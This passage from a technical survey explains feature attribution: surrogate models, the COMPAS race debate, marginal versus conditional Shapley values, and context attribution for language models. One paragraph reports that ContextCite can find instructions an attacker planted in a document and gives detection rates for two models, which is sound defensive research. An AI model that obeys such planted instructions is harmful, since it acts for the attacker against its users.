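The differences were small, and the results for the violence score were similar. For every model that used race, another model without it was almost as accurate. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

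Their criticism of the regression is sound, but this conclusion is stronger than the prediction errors support. Race improved the predictions in all eight comparisons, by 1.5% to 3%, and even a sizeable effect can change the error only slightly. Suppose half the defendants received an extra 0.21 points for a reason unrelated to the other features. Leaving that reason out of the linear model would raise its error from 0.562 to 0.572, the same difference as in the table. For a young defendant, 0.21 points is equivalent to being almost four years younger. Refitting ProPublica's regression with the curve in place of the age bands would be a more direct test, because it would show how far the race coefficient falls.

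The age curve also depends on assumptions. Rudin and colleagues fitted it to about a hundred people who seemed to have the lowest possible score for their age, but they had no data on the questions about work and education or about substance abuse, which also feed into the general score. They say that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. The missing questions are a problem for every analysis of these data. Race isn't an input in the formula that Northpointe published, but answers about jobs and schooling may differ between racial groups, and in a regression without those answers, their influence can appear as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues make the same criticism of the additive surrogates that Tan and colleagues fitted to COMPAS scores.

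The 2018 preprint also wrongly faulted ProPublica for using "a linear term for age". ProPublica used age bands, as the preprint's own replication of the regression shows. The published version, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), says instead that ProPublica "assumed a specific form for age". It also narrows the main claim, saying that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race "other than through age and criminal history".

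Northpointe also objected that models supposedly fitted without age still included age at first arrest, and that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the analysis had counted charges. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) describes these objections and replies that no dependence on age at first arrest could be found. When Rudin and colleagues counted arrests instead, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between the score and criminal history, which weakens their earlier suggestion that COMPAS hardly uses criminal history. On the shape of the age effect, Northpointe called the formula in its guide informal and said that transformations of variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that the real formula may transform age.

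The disagreement arises partly because the two sides asked different questions. ProPublica asked whether Black and white defendants with similar records get different scores, and Rudin and colleagues asked what the formula depends on. A feature can have a large coefficient in ProPublica's regression even if the formula doesn't use it. Reoffending within two years, for example, has a coefficient of 0.686, larger than the one for race, but COMPAS cannot have used it because it hadn't happened when the score was calculated. Its coefficient comes from its correlation with things that COMPAS did use. The race coefficient could have arisen in the same way, and the scores alone can't show how much of it did.

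### When the network itself could have learned something else

When features are correlated, different networks can fit the same training data equally well, just as different surrogates can fit the same network. If the true outcome in the first example is $x_1^2$, one network may learn $x_1^2$ and another $x_1 + 2x_2$, and both will be perfectly accurate on the three combinations in the data. A faithful surrogate of the second network should give weight to $x_2$.

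Geoscientists have measured the effect of correlated features with a benchmark of artificial sea-surface temperature maps. Each map has 460 ocean cells, and the target is a sum of 460 known curves, one per cell, so every cell's true contribution is known. The maps come in nine versions with increasing correlation between cells. For each version and each of four training-set sizes, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 maps, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting values, 360 in all. They then compared the true contributions with the attributions from KernelSHAP and from a method based on slopes.

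Stronger correlation made the attributions' agreement with the truth more variable but didn't lower it on average. With 1,000 training maps, the average even rose at first, probably because more uniform maps made the task easier. The spread widened sharply at the sixth of the nine correlation levels, where some attributions matched the truth well and others matched it worse than any had at low correlation. With a million training maps, nearly all the networks learned the true function, and their attributions agreed closely with the truth at every level.

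Two tests altered inputs and checked whether the output responded as the attributions predicted. Their results were similar at all levels of correlation, probably because the attributions described each network about equally well and the networks had learned different functions. This is less surprising than it may seem for KernelSHAP, which, with a fixed baseline, replaces cells regardless of their neighbours' values, so correlation between cells doesn't enter its calculation. KernelSHAP needed about 10,000 queries per map before repeated runs agreed.

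Where the ten networks' attributions in the benchmark agreed with one another, they also tended to agree with the true contributions. When the true contributions are unknown, disagreement among several trained networks therefore gives some warning that the data don't settle how to divide credit among correlated inputs. The benchmark tested only a sum of separate curves and one type of network, so this result may not carry over to functions with interactions. Networks can also agree because they share a bias. If they were all trained with the same penalty, for example, they could all divide the weight between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the same wrong way.

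### Breaking the correlation with queries

An analyst who can query the network can sample features independently, even if they are correlated in the data. For $f = 3x_1$, a linear surrogate fitted to such samples has coefficients of 3 and 0 for the two features, and first-order indices of 1 and 0. LIME's software for tabular data samples this way.

Breaking the correlation can also prevent the error caused by leaving a feature out of the surrogate. In the lender's data, a surrogate without postcodes gave the higher income a weight of 0.18. Suppose the analyst instead queries the network equally often with each of the four combinations of postcode and income. The average score is then 0.75 at both incomes, so a surrogate fitted to income alone gives income a weight of zero. The analyst still has to know that the postcode field exists and set it in the queries, but the surrogate no longer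 has to include it.

All four combinations exist among the lender's applicants, though two are less common. Using such rare but real combinations is the safest way to separate two features. At a correlation of 0.99 there may be hardly any of these, and independent sampling then produces mostly off-distribution inputs, for which the network's outputs may mean little. Outsiders can't query a system like COMPAS at all, so they can't use this remedy.

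### Grouping features

Another option is to treat correlated features as a group and report only their joint effect. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ both rise by one standard deviation, the output of $3x_1$ rises by 3. The ridge surrogate predicts a rise of 2.85, the sum of its two coefficients. This is an error of only 5%, although the surrogate is wrong about each feature separately. The pair accounts for all of the variance, so no overlap has to be divided between the two features.

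In the sea-temperature benchmark, adding up the attributions within two-by-two blocks of cells brought them much closer to the true contributions. The networks had differed mainly in which of several neighbouring cells they used, and the sum doesn't depend on that. Running KernelSHAP on whole blocks gave almost the same result as adding up the single-cell values. One would expect this when the true function has no interactions, because the effect of a block is then the sum of the effects of its cells.

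A total for a group of correlated features doesn't show how much the network relies on any one of them, so an applicant can't tell from a joint figure for income and postcode whether a lender's network uses income. The boundaries between groups are also partly arbitrary, since correlation fades gradually across a map and distant regions can vary together. For one network that forecasts coastal fog, grouping the same inputs differently led to opposite descriptions of its behaviour.

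Some features also belong together because the network multiplies them. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2025) study networks whose prediction is a sum of contributions, each from one feature or one group of features. In their theorems, they call features "correlated" when the target function multiplies them, whether or not the features vary together in the data. To measure how well a set of contributions describes the function, they start from an input of zeros and insert a subset of the features. The error for that subset is the gap between the resulting change in the function's output and the summed contributions of all groups that lie entirely within the subset. They add up these errors over every possible subset.

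For the function $x_1 x_2 + x_2 x_3$ at the input $(1, 1, 1)$, the lowest possible total error with one contribution per feature is 2, reached by giving 1 to $x_2$ and 0 to the others. Giving 1 to each of the groups $\{1, 2\}$ and $\{2, 3\}$ instead makes the error zero for every subset. You et al. prove that $m$ groups are always enough to reach zero error for a polynomial with $m$ terms. They also prove a lower bound on the error of single-feature contributions for sums of two such products, and in their calculations this bound grows exponentially with the number of features.

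The groups have to match the function's terms, which an analyst rarely knows in advance. Sum-of-Parts therefore trains one component to choose groups for each input and another to weight the predictions that an existing network makes from each group. This produces a new model with built-in attributions, so it is not a surrogate for the original network. The theorem is still useful for fitting surrogates because it shows that correlation in the data is a poor guide to these groups. In the $3x_1$ example, the two features have a correlation of 0.9 but don't interact. The inputs of the toy network $x_1 + 2x_2 + x_1 x_2$ interacted even though they were independent.

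### Reporting a range instead of one surrogate

If the data can't separate two features, the analyst can report how much the weights vary among all surrogates that fit about equally well. For $f = 3x_1$ and linear surrogates, this range has a simple formula. Among all those with a fidelity of at least $R^2$, the coefficient of $x_2$ lies between

$$\pm \, 3 \sqrt{\frac{1 - R^2}{1 - \rho^2}} .$$

With a minimum fidelity of 0.98, the limits are:

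| Correlation | Lowest coefficient of $x_2$ | Highest coefficient of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | −0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | −3.01 | 3.01 |

At a correlation of 0.99, surrogates that give all the weight to the unused feature pass the test, and so do some that give it a large negative weight. The range of weights that pass depends on the chosen fidelity and the type of surrogate. In the first example, only one linear surrogate fits the three combinations perfectly, so the analyst would see a range of weights only by also allowing curved surrogates.

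Rudin and colleagues mention an analysis of this kind for COMPAS by Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici. It searched all the models that approximate the scores well for those that depend most and least on race. When nobody can collect more data by querying the system, this is more useful than fitting a single regression. ProPublica presented one model in which race has a substantial weight, and Rudin and colleagues presented others that do almost as well without it. Reporting the range of dependence on race would have shown from the start that both kinds of model exist.

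## What should replace a feature that is removed?

The worked examples of KernelSHAP used one fixed baseline to fill in absent features. A table of data about real people has no obvious single baseline, so analysts usually fill in values from many records and average the outputs. When features are correlated, the result depends on how analysts choose those records.

### Marginal and conditional replacement

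Let $S$ be the set of features that keep their values from the case $x$, and let $X$ be a random input from the data. Marginal replacement draws the absent features from their overall distribution, whatever the kept values are:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}}) \right] = \int f(x_S, z) \, p(z) \, dz .$$

Here $z$ stands for the values of the absent features. To estimate this average, the analyst takes random training records, overwrites the features in $S$ with the case's values, and queries the network. Conditional replacement uses only inputs that already share the kept values:

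$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(X) \mid X_S = x_S \right] = \int f(x_S, z) \, p(z \mid x_S) \, dz .$$

In the lender example, when an income of £40,000 is the only feature present, marginal replacement draws the postcode from all 200 applicants, half of whom are northern, and gives an average score of 0.75. Conditional replacement draws it from the 100 applicants with that income, 80 of whom are northern, and gives an average of 0.84.

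If the features are independent, the kept values carry no information about the absent ones, so $p(z \mid x_S) = p(z)$ and the two formulas are identical. When features are correlated, the formulas usually give different value functions and therefore different Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee defined their value function by the conditional formula. Because it is hard to compute, they approximated it by the marginal formula, which is exact only when the features are independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue that this approximation causes serious errors and propose closer approximations to the conditional formula. Janzing and colleagues reply that the marginal formula is the right one, so approximating the conditional formula more closely makes the method worse.

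### Two features that are always equal

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second input. Both features are binary and always equal, and the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common. For the case (1, 1), the value functions are:

| Present features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
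| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |

Marginal and conditional replacement differ only when feature 2 is present alone. Marginal replacement draws $x_1$ from all records, so it is 0 half the time. Conditional replacement draws $x_1$ only from records with $x_2 = 1$, where $x_1$ is always 1.

Under marginal replacement, feature 1 adds 1/2 in either order and feature 2 adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 1/2 and 0. Under conditional replacement, whichever feature is added first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so both Shapley values are 1/4.

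A value of 1/4 for an unused feature is consistent with the null-player property of Shapley values, although it seems to violate it. Aas and colleagues themselves write that a nonzero value for a feature with no influence on the prediction "would be very odd". Janzing and colleagues explain that the property concerns the value function, not the network. Feature 2 never changes $f$, but it does change $v_{\text{cond}}$ when it joins the empty set.

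A network that computed $x_2$ instead of $x_1$ would give the same output on every real record. Conditional replacement assigns 1/4 to each feature in both networks, while marginal replacement assigns 1/2 to whichever feature the network uses. The two networks differ only on inputs such as (0, 1), which never occur in the data. The dispute is largely about whether an explanation should depend on a network's output for such inputs.

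### Inputs as causes of the output

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal replacement on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's actual features from the values entered into the network. Normally an applicant's real income determines the number in the income field. But anyone who can query the network can type in a different number, which breaks the link between the field and the applicant's real income without changing the other fields.

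In the notation for interventions, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S) \right] = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}}) \right] ,$$

and the right-hand side is marginal replacement. Setting the fields in $S$ doesn't affect the distribution of the remaining fields, which keep their correlations with one another. Conditioning on $X_S = x_S$ would change that distribution if the fields in $S$ are correlated with the others.

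The only causal fact the derivation needs is that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any network by construction. The analyst doesn't have to know whether higher pay leads people to move north or northern addresses lead to higher pay, because the intervention changes the values on the form. For the same reason, the result describes the inputs' effects on the output, averaged over the data, and not real-world effects. Attributions that use a causal graph of the world can differ from this result, although *Causal Shapley Values* shows that they equal the marginal values when a linear model's features are correlated only through a confounder.

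Janzing and colleagues also compared the formulas numerically. They drew three or ten features from correlated normal distributions and gave them random linear coefficients, with some fixed at zero. They ran each experiment 1,000 times. They then trained linear models on 10,299 records of smartphone sensor data to predict one randomly chosen feature from three others. They compared each attribution with $a_j (x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, the coefficient times the feature's value minus its average. Marginal replacement came closer to this benchmark, and was most precise for features with a coefficient of zero.

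For a linear function, however, this benchmark is the marginal Shapley value, so marginal replacement could differ from it only through sampling error. Aas and colleagues had instead counted the conditional Shapley values as the true ones. In their simulations with a linear model of three normally distributed features, standard KernelSHAP was less accurate than every conditional alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Both sets of simulations show how much the two kinds of value can differ, but neither gives a reason to prefer one kind over the other.

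### Off-distribution queries

The main objection to marginal replacement is that it combines values from different records into inputs that resemble no real case. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Marginal replacement would test this model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Training does little to constrain a network's predictions on such inputs. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small neural networks on data with two strongly correlated features, their predictions varied much more away from the data than near it.

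They mainly criticize permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much the model's error rises. This is marginal replacement of a single feature. In their simulations, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, five of which had a weight of 1. When two of those five had a correlation of 0.9, neural networks and random forests ranked both above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models kept the correct ranking.

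*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, a linear regression with products of feature pairs fitted to Boston house prices. For one house, the regression predicted a price of 6.0, in thousands of dollars, but the SHAP value for the property-tax rate was 448, far more than the average price of 22.5. One of the predictions used to compute that SHAP value was a price of about −1,000. Because the regression multiplies features together, unusual combinations of feature values can produce very large outputs. Extrapolation had a low overall impact for a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data. KernelSHAP already computes a model's outputs for such combinations, so plotting them takes little extra work and shows whether a particular network has this problem.

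Extrapolation does not explain all of the gap between marginal and conditional results. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test and took conditional importance, computed from the true function, as the correct answer. At a correlation of 0.9, this importance is 0.033 for each of the two correlated features. Shuffling one of them gives 0.167 with the same true function, which is correct everywhere and so involves no extrapolation. The fivefold difference comes from the definition of importance, because conditional replacement can hardly change a feature when a closely correlated one stays in place.

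Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that unrealistic inputs can also make the explanation of a perfectly accurate model wrong. In their artificial data, a normal record consists of 20 noisy copies of a hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five copies have the opposite value. A detector classified every record correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give its five largest attributions to those five features. Explanations using marginal replacement failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and two thirds when there was more. Those using conditional replacement failed far less often.

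The errors arose because mixing records with different hidden values creates new outliers. The detector may be right to flag these, but the flags have little to do with the record being explained. Images raise a similar problem. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to label any picture with many black pixels a dog. If the analyst removes pixels by painting them black, the explanation of a dog photograph will partly reflect this tendency.

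A network can behave differently on unrealistic queries than on real cases, so explanations that depend on such queries can be unreliable as audit evidence. Molnar and colleagues point out that extrapolating to such queries is a problem when studying behaviour under realistic conditions, but can be the correct choice when studying how the model responds outside its data. For instance, a lender that expects mistyped forms needs to know what its network does with them.

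### The information in a feature

Conditional replacement keeps inputs realistic, at least when the analyst knows the distribution well. Its Shapley values measure how much learning a feature's value changes the network's expected output, which can have the opposite sign to the effect of changing that feature. Take the function $f = 3x_1 - x_2$, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For the case (1, 1), marginal replacement gives Shapley values of 3 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, while conditional replacement gives 1.2 and 0.8. Raising $x_2$ alone lowers the output, but a high $x_2$ usually comes with a high $x_1$, so learning that $x_2$ is high raises the expected output.

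Differences of this size also occur in practice. Aas and colleagues explained a tree-based model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features. They sorted the features into twelve groups and summed the Shapley values within each. For one customer, the same group raised the probability of default the most under conditional replacement and lowered it the most under standard KernelSHAP. They trust the conditional result more because of their simulations, but those simulations took conditional Shapley values as the truth.

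A better argument for conditional replacement applies when the network is accurate. Frye and colleagues prove that if a classifier's probabilities are correct, $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is the true probability of the outcome given only the features in $S$. The attributions then measure how informative each feature is about the outcome itself.

They checked this on survey data with a random forest that predicts LSD use from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional Shapley values, averaged over the data, but differed from its marginal values. Since the retrained forests never had to handle unrealistic inputs, this is independent evidence that conditional values measure predictive information.

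Methods called "conditional" can give opposite results. Molnar and colleagues contrast conditional Shapley values with conditional permutation importance, which redraws one feature given all the others. In the example with two equal features, $x_2$ determines $x_1$, so redrawing $x_1$ never changes it. Conditional permutation importance is therefore zero for both features, including the one the network uses, while conditional Shapley values give credit to both.

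Estimating the conditional distribution is also difficult, since KernelSHAP needs it for many different sets of kept features. Aas and colleagues offer several methods. One assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which gives the conditional distributions by a formula. Another makes the same assumption after converting each feature to a normal scale. A third uses the training records, giving more weight to those whose kept features resemble the case. The third method works well when few features are kept, so they recommend using it for small sets and one of the normal-distribution methods for larger sets.

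The weighting method has a width, like LIME's kernel, and if it is very large, all records count equally and the result is marginal replacement again. Frye and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ directly, which adds another approximation. A conditional attribution can therefore be wrong because of a poor model of the data, even if every output of the network is correct.

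### Auditing whether a network uses a field

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data".

An audit of the lender's network is a clear case for marginal replacement. The score depends only on the postcode. For a southern applicant on £20,000, it is 0.15 below the average of 0.75, and the two rules divide this difference as follows:

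| Replacement | Postcode | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.15 | 0 |
| Conditional | −0.105 | −0.045 |

An auditor who relied on the conditional values might tell the applicant that a low income had reduced the score, although changing the income field would not change the score. All four combinations of postcode and income exist among the applicants, so marginal replacement requires no unrealistic queries here.

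Chen and colleagues tested this purpose on Lending Club loans. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a model with linear log-odds, a feature's marginal value equals the drop in log-odds from setting that feature to its average. The test is still a fair demonstration of what marginal values are good for, but it measured changes in the model's prediction, not in a real borrower's chance of default.

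Conditional values can also help an auditor look for an excluded characteristic, such as race, that other fields partly reveal. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 participants in an American health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not include body mass index, but when they added it to the explanation, conditional replacement gave it credit because it is correlated with the model's inputs. They acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis could also identify fields that reveal an excluded characteristic. A nonzero value would show that scores vary with the characteristic, but not that the model uses it as an input.

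### Learning which measurements are informative

A biologist may care less about a particular model than about which genes are worth testing in the laboratory. To study this case, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They fitted a lasso model to the response and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once using conditional values and once using marginal ones. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one, and both did better than chance.

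The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Marginal replacement gives a dropped gene no credit, even if it is one of the 40, whereas conditional replacement gives it some credit because it is correlated with genes that the lasso kept. For the same reason, conditional replacement also gives credit to genes that play no part in the response, so a high rank makes a gene a candidate cause but doesn't show that it is one.

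Changing how a model is fitted can also divide credit among correlated features, without conditional replacement. Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties and so divides weight among correlated genes. Its marginal values recovered the true genes about as well as the lasso's conditional values. Fitting it took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional quantities took six hours on a laptop. This comparison covers only linear models, so it may not apply to a neural network.

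If the model can be retrained, Hooker and Mentch recommend leaving a feature out, or shuffling it before training, and measuring how much accuracy the new model loses. This avoids querying the model on unrealistic inputs, but two features that carry the same information will both look unimportant, because the new model can use one in place of the other. They also advise removing correlated features in pairs.

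The choice of replacement still causes confusion. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it a source of controversy and applies both marginal and conditional replacement to American census data. It uses their common names, "interventional" and "observational" respectively, but lists the work of Aas and of Frye under "interventional" even though both argue for conditional replacement. Sarpong and Commey want studies to report which value function they used. Giving the function's formula is safer than giving only its name.

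## What do surrogates fitted to language models measure?

An analyst can often remove part of a language model's input by deleting it, because the input is text. Suppose someone gives a chatbot ten news articles, asks a question about them, and wants to know which passages led to the answer. The analyst can delete random sets of passages, record how the model's output changes, and fit a sparse linear surrogate, much as LIME does with the words of a review.

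*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea into a general method. It relies on language models producing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and giving every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer.

ContextCite first lets the model answer the question with the full context. It stores that answer, splits the context into $d$ sentences, and makes a set of ablated contexts by keeping or deleting each sentence with equal probability. For each ablated context, it queries the model for the probability of the stored answer. Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and let $p(v)$ be that probability. The surrogate is linear in the log-odds:

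$$\log \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)} \approx b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} b_i v_i .$$

A linear formula can give any number, so it suits log-odds, which are unbounded, better than probabilities. The lasso fits the coefficients, which are the sentences' scores. In the surrogate, including a sentence with score $b$ multiplies the odds of the answer by $e^b$. For example, Llama-3-8B was asked which artist had worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, and it named Steven Wilson. The four highest-scoring sentences were about Wilson or his album, with scores from 1.46 to 1.82. Including the top-scoring sentence multiplies the odds in the surrogate by about six.

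Fitting a surrogate takes few ablations if the answer depends on few sentences. The number needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of sentences that matter and $d$ is the number of sentences in the context. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because two sentences had most of the influence.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. In one test, they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. In another, they added up the scores of the sentences left in each random ablation and checked whether these totals ranked the ablations in the same order as the answer's actual probability. With only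 32 ablations, ContextCite consistently matched or outperformed the alternatives, which included scoring sentences by similarity of meaning and by the size of the model's gradients. Its lasso also found more influential sentences than the same regression with KernelSHAP's weights, especially with few ablations.

The method can also find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, the planted text had the highest score. In two sets of about twenty attacks on Phi-3-mini, it had the highest score in 90% and 85% of cases. In one of the misses, the model refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and the highest-scoring sentence was about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to discuss that sentence even without the attack, so the surrogate may have found a real cause of the refusal.

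Because public interfaces reveal so few probabilities, studies of this kind mostly use models that researchers can run themselves.

### Two passages with the same information

Suppose two passages each contain the answer. The model gives it with probability 1 if at least one passage is present and 0 if both are missing. (This example uses probabilities directly, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite.)

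The most direct score is the leave-one-out value, the fall in the answer's probability when one passage is deleted from the full prompt. It is 0 for each passage, because the other passage remains and is enough to produce the answer. The linear surrogate, fitted to evenly sampled ablations, is $0.25 + 0.5v_1 + 0.5v_2$. Adding a passage raises the probability by 1 when the other is absent and by 0 when it is present, and each coefficient is the average of these two effects, 0.5. The surrogate is off by 0.25 on all four combinations of passages, and its fidelity is $R^2 = 2/3$.

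Both results are correct. A publisher who wants to know whether withdrawing one article would change this answer can use the leave-one-out value, which shows that it wouldn't. The coefficient measures how much a passage helps on average when the other is included at random half the time, so it is more useful for finding out where the answer could have come from.

Suppose instead that the model needs both passages, perhaps because one names a company's founder and the other gives the founder's birthplace. The leave-one-out values are then 1 and 1. The linear surrogate is the same as for the fraud detector described earlier, so its coefficients are again 0.5 and 0.5, and it differs from the redundant case only in the constant. Someone who reads only the coefficients can't tell whether either passage is enough or both are needed.

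The coefficient and the fidelity both shrink as the number of copies grows. With $m$ passages that are each sufficient alone, a passage raises the probability only when all the others are absent, so its coefficient is $1/2^{m-1}$ and the fidelity is $m/(2^m - 1)$.

| Sufficient passages | Leave-one-out value | Linear coefficient | Shapley value | Fidelity of linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
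| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

With five copies of a passage and 32 ablations, there is a 36% chance that no ablation deletes all five copies. In that case the answer's probability never changes, so every score is zero even though the answer depends entirely on these copies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect a linear surrogate to fail when many sentences contain the same information.

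Even without copies, the coefficients describe prompts quite different from the one the user wrote. If a coin toss decides whether to keep each of 98 sentences, about 49 remain, and rarely fewer than 39 or more than 59. The surrogate is therefore fitted almost entirely to prompts missing around half their text, whereas a leave-one-out value describes a prompt missing one passage.

### Estimating every leave-one-out value

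Computing the leave-one-out values directly takes one query per passage, plus one for the full prompt. A long prompt therefore needs many queries, particularly if each token counts as a passage. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all the values with a number of model calls that doesn't depend on the prompt's length.

They replace deletion with a gradual change. Each passage has a weight $w_i$ that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). The weight acts on attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier tokens. Near the full prompt, they write the log-probability of a fixed answer as a Taylor series:

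$$\phi(w) = \phi(0) + \sum_i a_i w_i + \sum_{i,j} a_{ij} w_i w_j + \dots$$

Removing only passage $i$ sets $w_i$ to 1 and leaves the other weights at 0. The change in $\phi$ is therefore $a_i + a_{ii} + a_{iii} + \dots$, the sum of the coefficients that involve no other passage.

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, gives every $a_i$ at once. To estimate the later coefficients, the method changes all the weights together in random directions and computes how the gradient responds. It then drops outliers and averages the remaining estimates. For the few passages with the noisiest estimates, it computes the leave-one-out value directly.

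The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. Let $\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert_F$ be the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients of order $r$. Stability requires

$$\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

for every $B > 0$ and every order $r \ge 1$, with a bound $\alpha(B)$ that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. The later terms of the series must therefore shrink quickly, and the passages' combined influence must be limited. A hundred passages with slopes of 0.1 give a first-order norm of 1, while ten thousand such passages give 10. An answer that depends slightly on everything in a long report could break the assumption.

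If stability holds, the number of calls needed for an error of order $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method restricted to the same kind of call can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. These calls compute derivatives, so each takes more computation than an ordinary query and requires access to the model's parameters.

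They tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B with a prompt of twelve short news items, only the seventh of which answered the question of what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated. The gradient correctly identified this item as the most influential, so they computed its leave-one-out value directly and estimated the others, using eight random directions in each of 128 trials. The coefficients shrank in magnitude over the first four orders, as they should if stability holds. But the seventh item was always present in this test, so it covered only changes to the eleven irrelevant items. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that twelve direct deletions might have been faster. The theory is promising for very long prompts, but so far there is little evidence that stability holds for them. Even perfect estimates would give each of the two redundant passages a value of 0.

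### One surrogate for many prompts

ContextCite fits a new surrogate to every answer, which takes at least 32 queries each time. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that instead fits one surrogate per language model and applies it to new prompts.

For each new token, each of a language model's many attention heads gives every earlier token a weight that controls how much information the head takes from it. Averaging these weights over all heads is a way to score passages that takes little computation, but it isn't reliable. In the ContextCite tests, it performed nearly as well as the surrogate for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. One reason could be that different heads give high weights to different tokens. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head gave high weights to the three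 distances mentioned in the text, while others focused on words that seemed irrelevant.

AT2 gives each head its own coefficient. The score of passage $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{h} \theta_h A_h(s) ,$$

where $A_h(s)$ is the total attention that head $h$ gives to the passage, averaged over the answer's tokens. The coefficients $\theta_h$ are chosen so that the summed scores of the remaining passages correlate as strongly as possible with the answer's log-odds under random ablations. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the scores can rank the passages of one prompt, but a score of 2 has no fixed meaning in terms of odds.

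AT2 was trained on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each. This took about 64,000 runs of the language model, as many as ContextCite would need to explain 2,000 answers. Once trained, AT2 scores a new answer in less than half the time of a single run. It was tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with 400 examples from each of four datasets. On average, it did about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each answer with many ablations, and it consistently beat average attention and gradients. Training it on a general set of instructions worked almost as well as training it on the task being tested.

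The researchers also used AT2 to score the sentences of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B writes before its final answer. Here a high score means that hiding the sentence would make the final answer less probable. The results were again comparable to those of separate surrogates.

An AT2 score predicts what ablations would show, based on how the same model responded to other prompts. If a new prompt makes the model use its attention heads in an unusual way, the score could be wrong, and the only way to notice is to run a few ablations on that prompt.

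### Surrogates with interactions

As with the fraud detector, adding a product term makes the fit exact, and here its sign also separates passages that replace each other from passages that depend on each other. If present passages are coded as +1 and absent ones as −1, the two cases become

$$\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}(z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2) \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}(z_1 + z_2 + z_1 z_2) .$$

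The product term has a negative coefficient when either passage alone is enough for the answer, and a positive one when the answer needs both. In each case, the term accounts for the third of the variance that the linear surrogate missed.

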